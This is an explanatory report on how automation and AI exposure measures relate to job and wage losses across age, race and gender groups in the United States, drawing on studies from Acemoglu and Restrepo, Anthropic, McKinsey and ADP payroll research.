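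Following the same individuals over time gives better evidence. *Tasks and Black-white Inequality over the Long Twentieth Century* (Gray, O'Keefe and colleagues, 2024) compares men's occupations ten years apart, using the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has tracked American families since 1968. In recent data, among men who began with the same analytical rank, Black men ended up about ten ranks lower than White men. Black men were also more likely to be in physical work a decade later than White men who had started at the same level. Their concentration in physical jobs therefore develops partly within individual careers and is not only left over from older generations.

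Gray and colleagues also found that among men who began at the 75th percentile for routine manual work, White men were more likely to move towards analytical work, while Black men were more likely to move towards physical work. The comparison includes men who changed jobs for any reason, not just those who lost one. It leaves out men who had no occupation at the second date, and the study does not cover women.

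A worker's generation still matters. In the longer data series, Black workers' jobs were as physical in 1960 as White workers' jobs had been in 1900. The racial gaps in physical and analytical work narrowed by more than half between 1940 and 1980, and then progress stalled. A Black worker aged 60 in 2005 would have started working in the 1960s, while those gaps were still narrowing, but one aged 30 would have started after they had stopped.

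### Whether older workers are more at risk

Cole and colleagues suggest that the increase in routine work may make older workers more likely than younger ones to lose their jobs to automation. They single out Black and Hispanic men over 55, whose physical jobs robots might take over, but add that less physical work could allow these men to work longer. They do not test these ideas and have no data on job loss, AI use or retraining. Everyone in their sample had a job.

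Leaving out people without jobs is a particular problem when studying older workers. If a bookkeeper stops working at 58 because she cannot use the new software, she drops out of the figures, leaving only the bookkeepers who coped. Belbase and Chen conclude that computers affected older workers much like everyone else, but they base this on the mix of jobs among people still working.

Hudomiet and Willis (2021), in *Computerization, Obsolescence, and the Length of Working Life*, studied workers who left their jobs. They used surveys from 1984 to 2017 to measure the "knowledge gap" in each occupation, which is the difference between the shares of younger and older workers who used a computer at work. Because occupations adopted computers at different times, the researchers could compare generations in the same occupation that were at different points in their careers when computers arrived.

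Where the gap was larger, older workers earned less and more of them left the labour force. The effects were stronger for women and for workers in middle-skill jobs. In some of their models, Hudomiet and Willis compared older workers with workers in their forties, which helps rule out the possibility that an occupation was doing badly for everyone.

The increase in departures was temporary, and the knowledge gap had largely disappeared by 2017. This suggests that the disadvantage came more from belonging to particular generations than from old age itself. When personal computers began to spread through offices in the early 1980s, someone who turned 60 in 1995 was already in their late forties, while someone who turned 60 in 2017 was then about 25.

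## Did routine work predict which groups lost ground in earlier automation?

From 1980 to 2016, real wages fell for the groups of American workers who did the most routine work in automating industries. Groups who did as much routine work in other industries tended to fare better, so the amount of routine work a group did only partly predicted whether it would lose ground.

Most of the evidence on pay comes from one large study. The *Supplement to "Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality"* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) divides workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race and immigrant status. For each group, it estimates task displacement, the share of the group's work that machines took over, and compares it with the change in the group's pay.

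### Estimating how much work a group lost

Nobody kept a record of which tasks passed from people to machines, so Acemoglu and Restrepo infer the losses from the change in labour's share of income in 49 industries between 1987 and 2016. That share falls when machines take over tasks. To divide each industry's loss among its workers, they assume that machines can take over only routine tasks and that every group in an industry loses the same proportion of its routine tasks. They count an occupation as routine if it scores in the top 30 percent on their routine index.

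For each industry where a group works, they multiply three numbers:

(share of the group's pay earned in the industry) × (routine share of the group's pay there ÷ routine share of all pay there) × (percentage fall in the industry's labour share)

The sum over all industries is the group's task displacement. The table shows this calculation for an invented group of men who make cars or work in construction.

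| Industry (invented figures) | Share of group's pay | Routine share of group's pay there | Routine share of all pay there | Fall in labour share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car making | 60% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 0.6 × 1.6 × 20 = 19.2% |
| Construction | 40% | 30% | 30% | 5% | 0.4 × 1 × 5 = 2.0% |

By this estimate, machines took over 21.2 percent of the men's work. Suppose a group of women earns all its pay in hospitals. Routine jobs provide 60 percent of the women's pay and 40 percent of all pay in hospitals. If labour's share in hospitals falls by 4 percent, the women's task displacement is 1.5 × 4, or 6 percent. Both groups earn 60 percent of their pay from routine jobs overall, but the men lose three and a half times as much work because car makers automated more.

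The formula assumes that machines took only routine tasks, so comparing its estimates with wages cannot show whether machines took other tasks too. It also assigns Black and White workers the same estimated displacement if they have the same mix of industries and routine jobs, even if employers laid off Black workers first.

### What happened to pay and employment

The next table ranks the real groups by task displacement and divides them into fifths. The employment rate is the percentage of people in the group who had a job.

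| Task displacement | Average displacement | Change in real hourly wage, 1980–2016 | Change in employment rate, in points | Share male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 4.8% | +26.5% | 0.0 | 80% |
| Second fifth | 15.5% | +5.9% | −0.8 | 62% |
| Middle fifth | 21.0% | +3.1% | −3.7 | 55% |
| Fourth fifth | 25.0% | −5.1% | −8.7 | 66% |
| Highest fifth | 28.9% | −12.0% | −16.2 | 99% |

The groups that lost the most work were almost entirely men without a college degree, and more than a third of them had not finished high school. In the fifth of groups that lost the least work, 87 percent had a degree. The 12 percent fall in pay between 1980 and 2016 compares one generation of workers with the next rather than tracking the same people, since someone who was 40 in 1980 was 76 in 2016.

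An extra 10 percentage points of displacement predicted wage growth about 15 points lower among groups of men and 16 points lower among groups of women. Before adjusting for other factors, displacement accounted for 84 percent of the differences in wage growth among men's groups and 53 percent among women's. But the shares ranged from 41 to 89 percent for men and from 47 to 130 percent for women, depending on what else the calculation included. A share can exceed 100 percent if other influences pushed pay in the opposite direction. For all 500 groups together, most versions of the calculation in the supplement give a share between about 40 and 75 percent.

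Even the lower end of that range is large for one variable. Acemoglu and Restrepo also tested displacement against education, the more familiar explanation for rising wage inequality. College graduates' wages grew by 37 log points more than high-school graduates' wages (for small changes, a log point is about one percent). After they accounted for task displacement, the difference was between −3 and 4 log points. Much of the apparent reward for a degree may therefore reflect the work that less educated people lost.

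Routine work predicted losses when combined with an industry where labour's share was falling. When Acemoglu and Restrepo included both displacement and each group's concentration in routine jobs in the same calculation, displacement was still strongly related to wages, but the estimate for routine jobs was close to zero.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also replaced their routine index with the economist Michael Webb's measures of how suitable occupations are for automation by robots or software. Before other adjustments, displacement calculated from Webb's robot measure accounted for 69 percent of the differences in wage growth between groups, and his software measure gave 68 percent. Two alternative definitions of routine work gave 52 and 76 percent. The result therefore doesn't depend on one way of labelling jobs, which also means the wage data can't show whether machines replaced people because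 the work was routine or because of some other feature these measures share.

Some of the displaced workers' losses spread to other groups. If a factory worker loses his job and applies to warehouses, he competes with people who already work there, and their pay may fall. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these ripple effects. Their model of the whole economy explains 93 percent of the changes in relative wages without ripple effects but 47 percent with them, because the competition spreads some of the damage to groups that lost less work directly. Including ripple effects reduces the predicted fall in wages from 15.1 percent to 8.4 percent for men who did not finish high school, but increases it from 2.8 percent to 3.4 percent for women who did not.

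### Trade, unions and other explanations

Labour's share of income can fall for reasons other than automation. Cheap imports may close factories, weaker unions may lose pay disputes, and dominant firms may raise their profit margins. Any of these could also hurt factory workers who did routine jobs.

As a check, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared the change in labour's share with each industry's use of robots, dedicated machinery and specialised software. The three technologies together accounted for 45 percent of the differences between industries. That figure stayed between 40 and 46 percent when Acemoglu and Restrepo added other possible causes one at a time, including imported parts, Chinese competition, profit margins and the decline of unions. None of the other causes had a statistically clear effect.

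They then recalculated displacement using only the part of the fall in labour's share that the three technologies predicted. The pattern barely changed. Wages in the highest fifth again fell by 12.0 percent, and the employment rate fell by 18.5 points. The relation also held in both 1980 to 2000 and 2000 to 2016, although China's effect on American manufacturing differed greatly between the two periods.

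The check is helpful but not decisive, because 49 industries are too few to separate causes that tend to occur together. Once the calculation includes the decline of unions, the estimate for robots is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The recalculated displacement also assumes that an industry's use of these technologies is unrelated to other influences on labour's share. That assumption would be wrong for a car maker that bought robots partly to weaken a union.

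A more technical problem is that wages are part of labour's share, so a pay cut could reduce the share even if machines took over no work. Correcting for this requires an assumption about how easily employers can substitute machines for people. When the analysis also adjusts separately for routine jobs and for falling labour shares, displacement explains 87 percent of the differences in wage growth if substitution is assumed to be fairly hard. If it is assumed to be fairly easy, the figure is 30 percent and the relation could be due to chance. In simpler versions of the analysis, the relation holds under both assumptions. There is good evidence that groups doing routine work in automating industries lost ground, but how much of the loss automation caused is much less certain.

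### Whether people left routine jobs or never entered them

In *Disappearing routine jobs*, Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu (2017) found that most of the decline in routine jobs over the previous 35 years came from a small set of demographic groups whose members became less likely to hold one. The same groups accounted for a substantial part of the rise in the number of people without work and of the growth in low-wage nonroutine manual jobs.

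*The who and how of disappearing routine jobs* (Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues, 2014) studied people moving into and out of jobs. It found that middle-wage routine employment declined because fewer people entered it, not because more people left. It also found that workers in routine cognitive jobs, who tended to be educated women, were moving up to better occupations.

The two results are compatible because they concern different people. A clerk who becomes an office manager has gained from the change. A school leaver who would once have become a clerk but now serves food has lost from it, although no employer dismissed her. A comparison of demographic groups would include her, but a study of displaced workers would not. In a companion paper, *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs* (2014), Cortes and colleagues found that changes in the moves young people made played a primary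 role in the fall of routine employment, while changes in the make-up of the population mattered relatively little.

### Why shrinking occupations grow older

If employers shrink an occupation by hiring fewer young people, the average age of its workers rises. Autor and Dorn (2009), in *This Job Is "Getting Old"*, proposed using this rise to identify declining occupations, and confirmed that workers' average age rises in shrinking occupations and falls in growing ones.

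Suppose an occupation has 900 workers, with 20 at each age from 20 to 64, and everyone retires at 65. Their average age is 42. If employers hire nobody for ten years and nobody leaves early, 200 workers retire and the occupation shrinks by more than a fifth without any layoffs. The remaining 700 workers are all between 30 and 64, and their average age is 47.

This helps explain the age patterns in Cole and colleagues' census figures. With occupations kept at their 2005 scores, the youngest White women fell sharply in the ranking for routine cognitive work by 2019, while the generation approaching retirement stayed near the top. Young women seem not to have entered these jobs, while older women kept theirs. An older group's high routine score can therefore mean that its members kept their jobs when the occupation stopped hiring.

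Workers who keep their jobs in a shrinking occupation are still at risk, because if they lose those jobs they will find few similar openings. Autor and Dorn's results for 1980 to 2005 suggest that education did not fully protect older workers from this risk. In their census data on 330 occupations, those in the top and bottom tenths of the skill range grew by 10 to 25 percent relative to total employment. They also found that in local labour markets that started with many middle-skill jobs, growth in low-skill occupations made up for almost all the middle-skill jobs that workers without a college education lost. College-educated workers made up their losses about equally in high-skill and low-skill occupations, but almost all of the high-skill gains went to the young. Older college-educated workers increasingly ended up in lower-paying occupations.

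These are changes in where each age group worked, and they don't trace individual careers. An older graduate in a low-paying job in 2005 might have moved down from a better one or been in similar work all along.

### Why women often moved up and men did not

Routine jobs disappeared in offices as well as factories. The Center for American Progress (2010) described shrinking opportunities in clerical and sales work as well as in production and craft work. Women had much to lose from the decline of office jobs. Chuan and Zhang (2023) report in *Automation & College Gender Gap* that 70 percent of working women without a college education held routine jobs in 1970, such as secretary, typist or telephone operator. By 2000, secretarial work's share of all jobs had fallen by 66 percent, and typing's share had fallen by 95 percent.

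But women's groups did not suffer the largest losses in pay. When Acemoglu and Restrepo ranked groups by only the displacement that technology predicted, women made up 62 percent of the middle fifth, where more than three-quarters of workers had finished high school but gone no further. Real wages in that fifth rose by 5.7 percent, and the employment rate fell by less than one percentage point. The fifth with the most displacement, where wages fell by 12 percent, was 99.9 percent male.

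Part of the difference is that groups in the highest fifth lost more work, with displacement averaging 28 percent, compared with 19 percent in the middle fifth. A likely reason is that almost every industry employed secretaries and clerks, including industries where labour's share held up, whereas routine manual jobs were mostly in factories, where robots and other machines were spreading. Estimates for groups of women show that high displacement did reduce their pay.

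The jobs also prepared people for different work. A secretary who already dealt with callers, organised records and knew how the office ran had some of the skills for the analytical and interpersonal work that was growing. A machine operator's nearest alternative was more often another physical job. Education widened this difference. Women increasingly went to college, and the decline of typing and secretarial work gave those leaving school an extra reason to go, because without a degree they had fewer decently paid jobs to choose from than men did. Some of women's upward movement therefore happened between generations, as typists' daughters became professionals, and is little evidence of what happened to the typists themselves.

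In *Task reallocation*, Scotese (2022) followed individual Americans who started work around the beginning of the computer age. She used 162 O*NET items to build finer task measures than usual, and counted an occupation as intensive in a task if it scored in the top tenth. Among people without a four-year college education who left routine work, between 45 and 64 percent entered an occupation intensive in at least one abstract task, depending on the kind of routine work they had left. Only 17 to 23 percent entered nonroutine physical work. Another 13 to 22 percent entered occupations, mostly low-skill, that were not intensive in any task she measured.

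That is a more hopeful picture than the usual one, in which less educated workers leave routine jobs mainly for physical or service work. The difference is partly due to Scotese's method. She uses several abstract measures and counts an occupation as abstract if it scores high on any one of them, so a job without a high score on a broad abstract measure can still qualify. Her wage results are more mixed. Most moves into abstract work were associated with higher pay, but moves into physical work or the low-skill remainder were associated with significant pay cuts, which grew over time. Among people without a college education, about as many entered tasks associated with pay cuts as entered abstract tasks associated with pay rises.

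Scotese's data cover people who left routine work for any reason, so they do not show how people fared after an employer cut their job. A clerk promoted to office manager counts the same as one forced out by a layoff, and people who chose to leave presumably did better than those who were laid off.

Automation also explains only part of women's gains relative to men. After adjusting for education, industry and some other differences, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that women's wages grew 19 log points more than men's from 1980 to 2016. Adjusting for task displacement as well reduced that difference to between 9 and 13 points, because men had lost more work to machines. In their full model, where displaced men compete for other groups' jobs, automation raised women's wages relative to men's by only about 2 percent.

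## Does AI replace the tasks the taxonomy calls routine?

AI can do much of the work that economists call routine cognitive, such as data entry, and a good deal of nonroutine work, such as programming and legal research. It does far less of the routine manual work in factories and warehouses, where automation depends on robots. A high routine score therefore doesn't reliably indicate that a group is exposed to AI.

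Economists use exposure scores to estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Researchers build most of them from O*NET's descriptions of each occupation. People or AI systems judge each task or ability, and researchers average the judgements into one number per occupation. Two older scores are still common in research.

### How the first exposure scores were made

Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors published the first measure, "suitability for machine learning", in 2018. According to *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), seven people rated each work activity in each occupation from 1 to 5 on 23 questions about whether a machine could do it. The occupation's score is the average rating, with more weight on activities that O*NET lists as important to the job.

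Exposure scores vary little across the occupations in Hyman and colleagues' data, with an average of 3.47 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Splitting occupations at the median into "high" and "low" exposure, as they do, therefore puts many jobs with nearly the same score in different groups.

The second score is about language models, the AI systems trained on text that power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, sorted O*NET's 19,265 tasks into three classes. A task is fully exposed if a chatbot alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. It is partly exposed if that would require extra software built around the language model. All other tasks are unexposed. The score is then:

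Exposure = share of tasks fully exposed + 0.5 × share of tasks needing extra software

Human raters judged 14 percent of tasks in the average occupation to be fully exposed and another 32 percent to be exposed only with extra software. Tasks in the second group count half, so the average score is 0.14 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.30. A task counts as exposed if a worker could do it in half the time, and the worker may still be needed for the remaining time. Hyman and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe the score as the share of tasks that language models can complete.

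The weight of 0.5 on partly exposed tasks is a judgement about how much the need for extra software would hold companies back. With a weight of 0 the average would be 0.14, and with a weight of 1 it would be 0.46. The ratings are also rough. Human raters and GPT-4, an early-2023 language model, chose the same class only about two-thirds of the time. Eloundou and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, say their raters knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations.

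Both scores are out of date. The first dates from 2017, before today's chatbots existed, and the second reflects what language models could do in early 2023.

### Which kinds of task the scores pick up

Hyman and colleagues compared both scores with Acemoglu and Autor's task measures. The 2018 score rises strongly with routine cognitive work. The language-model score rises with routine cognitive work and also with nonroutine cognitive work, which includes analytical and interpersonal tasks. The 2018 score is therefore high for mostly the same jobs as the routine measures, while the language-model score is also high for professional and managerial jobs that looked safe under those measures.

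Eloundou and colleagues found a similar pattern for routine work. Among occupations alike in pay and on other automation measures, exposure scores were about 0.04 higher for each standard deviation of routine cognitive work and 0.11 lower for each standard deviation of routine manual work. The 0.04 figure probably understates the link between routine cognitive work and exposure, because the comparison also holds constant the 2018 score, which itself tracks routine cognitive work.

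They found lower exposure in occupations that depend on science and critical thinking, and higher exposure in those that depend on writing and programming. This seems to contradict the link with nonroutine work, but each estimate holds the other skills constant, and analytical jobs often require a lot of writing or programming too. An analyst who writes reports all day can be highly exposed even if the critical thinking in the job lowers the score. The ratings also date from when language models were much worse at reasoning.

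AI can now do some of the work that the taxonomy calls nonroutine. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the best public models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The tasks had checkable answers and were mostly about software. Writing a complex program means solving new problems, which is nonroutine analytical work by the 2003 definition. Language models can do it because they learn from examples and don't need written rules.

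The routine category still describes a real feature of jobs, but automation is no longer limited to routine tasks. *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), likewise counts cognitive work that once seemed resistant to automation among the work AI affects.

### What measures from 2025 and 2026 add

Newer studies look at what people use AI for and how good the results are. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a measure called observed exposure. It counts a task only if a language model could in theory speed it up and people already use Claude for it at work often enough. Tasks that Claude automates get full weight, and tasks where it assists a person get half. Anthropic then averages the tasks, weighting each by its share of the working day.

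The gap between possible and actual use was large. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory help with 94 percent of tasks, but Claude's observed coverage was 33 percent. Eloundou and colleagues rated approving prescription refills as fully exposed, for example, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. Legal limits and the need for special software or for a person to check the work can all slow adoption.

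Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers, who do some of the most routine office work, were at 67 percent. So people were using AI heavily for both routine and nonroutine cognitive work. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks, bartenders and dishwashers, had no measurable coverage.

Observed exposure has its own bias, since it covers only one company's products and Claude is especially popular for coding. National survey research by Bick and co-authors, cited by the investment firm Apollo (2026), avoids that problem. It found that existing exposure scores explained only about half of the variation in AI use between workers. Much of the rest came from differences between individuals, so two bookkeepers with the same exposure score may use AI very differently.

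Mertens and co-authors (2026) asked experienced workers whether they would accept a language model's output. In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) used those results to estimate the share of tasks that language models complete without human edits. They multiplied the share of tasks where AI could save at least 10 percent of the time by the share of outputs that workers found at least minimally sufficient. For legal occupations, this gives 85 percent × 49.8 percent, or about 42 percent of tasks. Estimates across job families range from 12 percent in construction to 52 percent in computer and mathematical work.

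These figures are averages across 41 models released from 2023 to 2025, so they understate what the best models can do now. Workers accepted about 60 percent of outputs across all the models, but about 70 percent of those from the leading models of late 2025.

All these measures assess tasks one at a time. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, argue that this misses the effect of AI agents, which can plan and carry out a sequence of tasks. For example, an agent can make some of a paralegal's decisions about which clause to research first and when to ask the lawyer in charge. Assessed task by task, the job might seem safe even if AI could do 80 percent of its tasks, because a person would still have to make those decisions.

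The argument is sound, but their score is a weak test of it. They identify tasks that need a person by looking for keywords such as "negotiate", so they miss tasks worded differently, such as consulting clients to resolve problems. They also multiply every occupation's score by an assumed adoption rate. For the San Francisco area, their formula puts that rate at 0.60 in 2025 and 0.91 in 2030, which raises every score by about half. Their finding that 93 percent of the occupations they studied would face at least moderate risk there by 2030 depends heavily on this assumption.

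Other economists think averaging tasks can overstate the danger, and *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reviews their objections. If the tasks AI cannot do are bottlenecks, an employer may still need the worker even when AI speeds up the other tasks. The effect on pay and employment may also depend on how much expertise the remaining tasks require. AI can therefore affect two jobs with the same average exposure very differently.

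### Robots and the two kinds of manual work

Language-model scores are low for manual work almost by definition, so physical jobs need a separate measure. Older robot measures, such as Webb's, relied on patents and mostly covered machines built for structured, repetitive manufacturing tasks. Sartor and colleagues released a broader measure in October 2026. They used 78 documents to list 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and moving over the ground. A language model then rated how closely each capability relates to each of the 52 worker abilities in O*NET, such as manual dexterity.

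Each ability gets a robotics score, R, which is the sum of its ratings across the 16 capabilities. An occupation's exposure is the weighted average of these scores:

Robotics exposure = Σ (R × w) / Σ w

An ability's weight w increases with its importance to the job and the level the job requires. Suppose manual dexterity has an R of 9 and written comprehension an R of 2. A packer with weights of 0.5 on dexterity and 0.1 on comprehension would score (4.5 + 0.2) / 0.6, or 7.8. A clerk with the weights reversed would score 3.2. These numbers are invented, and real scores use all 52 abilities. Sartor and colleagues then rescale the scores so that the average occupation scores zero and one point is one standard deviation.

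The 20 most exposed occupations include sewing machine operators, who repeat set movements, but also truck drivers and tree trimmers, who have to adapt to their surroundings, so the line between routine and nonroutine matters less for this measure too. The table combines these results with those on language models. The robotics column is based on job families because Sartor and colleagues did not compare their scores with Acemoglu and Autor's.

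| Task type | Language-model exposure | Robotics exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytical | Higher | Low |
| Nonroutine interpersonal | Higher, when combined with analytical work | Low |
| Routine cognitive | Higher | Low in office jobs |
| Routine manual | Lower | High |
| Nonroutine physical | Low, because few physical tasks count as exposed | High |

The job families most exposed to AI are generally the least exposed to robotics, with a correlation of −0.93 between the two rankings across 22 job families. People already use language models at work, while the robotics scores describe what robots could affect if they learned to handle unfamiliar objects and places. Sartor and colleagues call their robotics scores an upper bound because they don't account for cost, safety rules or the limits of current hardware. Airline pilots are among the 20 most exposed occupations, which is a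 good reason not to treat the ranking as a forecast of job losses.

### Four jobs on three measures

The table applies the measures to an office clerk, a paralegal, a packer and a home health aide. Routine task intensity (RTI) is again ln(R) − ln(M) − ln(A), where R, M and A are a job's scores for routine, nonroutine manual and abstract work. Those three scores are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10. The exposure scores are real, but each is an average from Sartor and colleagues for a whole job family. Their language-model scores come from Edward Felten and co-authors, who rate the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks.

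| Job | Invented R, M, A | RTI | Job family | Language-model exposure | Robotics exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerk | 7, 2, 3 | 0.15 | Office and administrative support | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Paralegal | 5, 1, 7 | −0.34 | Legal | 1.39 | −1.43 |
| Packer | 8, 6, 1 | 0.29 | Transportation and material moving | −0.73 | 1.01 |
| Home health aide | 3, 6, 5 | −2.30 | Healthcare support | −0.36 | 0.00 |

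The old and new measures agree for office clerks. Their work is routine, and language models can do much of it. Hyman and colleagues also found office clerks, cashiers and customer service representatives among the main occupations in the top fifth on the 2018 score.

The measures differ most for the paralegal. Research and drafting make the job less routine than the clerk's, but its job family has twice the language-model exposure of the clerk's. Legal occupations rank second of the 22 job families on language-model exposure but only tenth on the share of tasks that AI completes acceptably, because workers reject about half of its output.

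The packer has the highest RTI of the four but below-average exposure to language models. The threat to this job comes from robots and depends on whether they can pick up objects of different shapes cheaply and reliably enough. A language model could affect packers indirectly, for example by changing how a warehouse plans its orders, but none of these scores measures that.

The home health aide has a very low RTI and below-average exposure to language models. The aide's job family has average exposure to robotics, but it includes people who do different work, so the figure for aides alone could be higher or lower. Physically collaborating with and assisting people matters more to the overall robotics ranking than any other capability on the list. Jobs like this one could change a great deal if robots learned to lift and steady patients safely.

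### What the measures predict for each group

None of these studies scores the age, race and gender groups that Cole and colleagues used. The predictions below are therefore inferred from the kinds of task each group does, and they concern exposure to AI rather than job loss.

Older women in clerical work should rank as exposed to AI on both the 2018 score and the language-model score, because both rise with routine cognitive work. The prediction is weaker for older Hispanic women, whom Cole and colleagues ranked well below other older women for this kind of work.

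White and Asian professionals probably have high exposure mainly on the language-model score. Both groups rank high for analytical work, and older White men rank near the bottom for routine cognitive work. A measure based on routine tasks would have rated many of these workers as safe.

Anthropic's data support both predictions. Using a survey from just before ChatGPT's release in 2022, Anthropic compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI with workers who had none. The share of women was 16 percentage points higher in the exposed group, the share of White workers was 11 points higher, and the share of Asian workers was almost twice as high. The exposed workers also earned 47 percent more on average and tended to be older.

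The gender difference extends beyond the United States. Murugan and colleagues found that women were more exposed to AI than men in 126 of 138 countries. Differences between men's and women's employment in white-collar and sales work accounted for 88 percent of the variation in this exposure gap across countries. In India and Pakistan, where more women work on farms or in household businesses, men were more exposed.

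Black and Hispanic men are likely to be exposed mainly to robotics. Among older workers, they rank above White men in both routine manual and nonroutine physical work.

The robotics data clearly support the gender part of this prediction. Sartor and colleagues found a correlation of −0.55 between an occupation's robotics exposure and the share of its workers who are women. Their results by race are much weaker. Exposure falls modestly as the Asian share of an occupation rises and shows no clear trend with the White or Black share. They do not describe a trend for Hispanic workers.

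This doesn't rule out higher exposure among Black men. The Black share of an occupation counts men and women together, and older Black women rank far below older Black men for both kinds of manual work. High exposure among Black men could therefore be missed in the average. The comparison also gives a small occupation as much weight as one with millions of workers. Testing the prediction would require matching the robotics scores to individual workers in the census data and averaging them for each combination of race and gender.

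### McKinsey's forecast by race

McKinsey forecasts that Black and Latino workers are about 20 percent more likely than White workers to need an entirely new occupation by 2035 (Gioino, 2026, *Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers*). The forecast, published in November 2026, covers automation in general, including robots.

McKinsey's researchers mapped work activities across about 900 occupations and compared projected demand for labour in 2025 and 2035, according to EconoTimes' *McKinsey says AI may widen US mobility gaps by race* (2026). They combined this with data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the American Community Survey. Like Cole and colleagues, they found differences between groups that depend on people's occupations.

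McKinsey projects that automation could take over a similar share of work in every racial group, but it expects a larger share of the automated hours to be displaced for Black and Latino workers. It counts automated hours as displaced if employers then need less labour, and as augmented if the technology helps workers produce more or frees them for other work. The projected displaced shares are 41 percent for Latino workers, 40 percent for Black workers, 37 percent for White workers and 36 percent for Asian workers.

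To decide which hours are displaced, McKinsey looks at whether a task is standardised, easy to check and low-stakes if something goes wrong. Answering a routine billing question fits that description, while adjusting a patient's dose of medicine does not. These criteria are close to the old idea of routine work, but in 2003 being routine determined whether a machine could do a task at all, whereas here it helps determine whether an employer will let the machine do it without a person. That may be a better use of the distinction now that machines can do both routine and nonroutine work, though McKinsey assumes employers decide this way and its forecast does not test that assumption.

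Physical work also contributes to the gap. It takes up 39 percent of Latino workers' hours and 35 percent of Black workers' hours, compared with 26 percent for White workers. Latino workers hold 43 percent of jobs as hand packers and packagers, 2.3 times their share of the workforce. But some of the threatened jobs involve handling information as well as objects. Black workers hold 37 percent of jobs as postal mail sorters and processors, an occupation in which McKinsey expects demand to fall by more than half.

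The differences in displacement are too small to explain the whole 20 percent. If automation takes over the same share of everyone's work, displacing 40 percent of the automated hours instead of 37 percent makes displacement only about 8 percent more likely for Black workers, and about 11 percent more likely for Latino workers at their rate. The rest presumably comes from where new demand appears. Based on the jobs people hold today, McKinsey projects that total work hours will grow by 2.1 percent for Black workers and 1.4 percent for Latino workers by 2035, compared with 3.4 percent for White workers and 5.8 percent for Asian workers.

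A gap of 20 percent is also smaller in absolute terms than it sounds. Ramírez and colleagues, whose report supplies the national estimates, expect about 11 million people, or 7 percent of employees, to need a new occupation. If the figure for White workers were 6.5 percent, 20 percent more would be 7.8 percent, a difference of 13 workers in every thousand. The national estimate itself ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how fast companies adopt automation and how much it reduces demand for labour. Ramírez and colleagues describe their numbers as model outputs that depend on a set of assumptions, not as measurements.

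McKinsey's forecast and Anthropic's data may seem to disagree about who is at risk because they measure different things. Anthropic measures where people already use a language model, whether or not it threatens their jobs, and finds more White, Asian and highly paid workers in the most exposed jobs. These could include a White financial analyst who uses AI all day and keeps her job. McKinsey forecasts where employers will need fewer people, and it includes robots, so its forecast could cover a Latino packer who never uses AI but loses his job to a machine.

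## Which groups do the employment data through 2026 show being hurt?

By mid-2026, the clearest employment shortfall was among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, because employers were hiring fewer of them. Women without a college degree had also lost ground in exposed jobs. Older workers mostly kept their jobs, but those who lost exposed jobs took longer to find another. There is little evidence on race, and for every group it is uncertain how much of the change AI caused.

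### Fewer jobs for people starting out

The main evidence on age comes from the records of ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses these records to follow millions of workers month by month up to September 2025. In the occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development and customer service, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 6 percent since late 2022, while employment of older workers had grown by 6 to 9 percent.

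Their main estimate was a 16 percent fall in young workers' employment in exposed jobs relative to less exposed ones. The estimate adjusts for changes that affected a whole firm, such as a software company cutting all its hiring because borrowing has become expensive. Employment of experienced workers remained stable.

In an August 2026 revision with data up to June, Brynjolfsson and colleagues replaced this figure with a simpler one. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had about 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had grown as fast as the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

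The 16 and 19 percent figures come from different calculations, so comparing them does not show the trend. By the new method, the shortfall grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. The older method has also become less dependable. After Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match job titles to exposure scores, estimates that adjust for each firm still pointed to a decline, but their precision depended on which firms were included.

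Employers reduced the number of young workers mainly by hiring fewer of them. Young people became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in occupations highly exposed to AI as in those with little exposure.

The kind of AI use also matters. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude by whether the AI does a task for someone (automation) or helps them do it (assistance). Occupations one standard deviation higher on automation had about 10 percent lower employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds. The effect shrank with each older age group and was close to zero for workers over 40. Occupations higher on assistance showed no such slowdown, and their employment of workers aged 41 to 49 grew slightly faster. This is the best evidence in the study that AI plays a part, because high interest rates or disrupted schooling would not obviously produce the same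 pattern.

The 19 percent figure covers only ADP's clients, which include a larger share of large firms and of workers in exposed occupations than the country as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared ADP's payroll data with the American Community Survey for 2022 to 2024. In the payroll data, young workers' employment grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The difference was only 2 points in the survey, which could be due to chance.

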